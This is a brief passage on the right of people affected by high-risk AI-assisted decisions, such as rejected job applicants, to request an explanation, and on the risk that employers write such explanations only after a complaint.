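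Someone seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a rejected job applicant, can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This gives an employer a reason to keep notes. But the employer could write the explanation after a complaint arrives, when it has a strong incentive to defend the decision.
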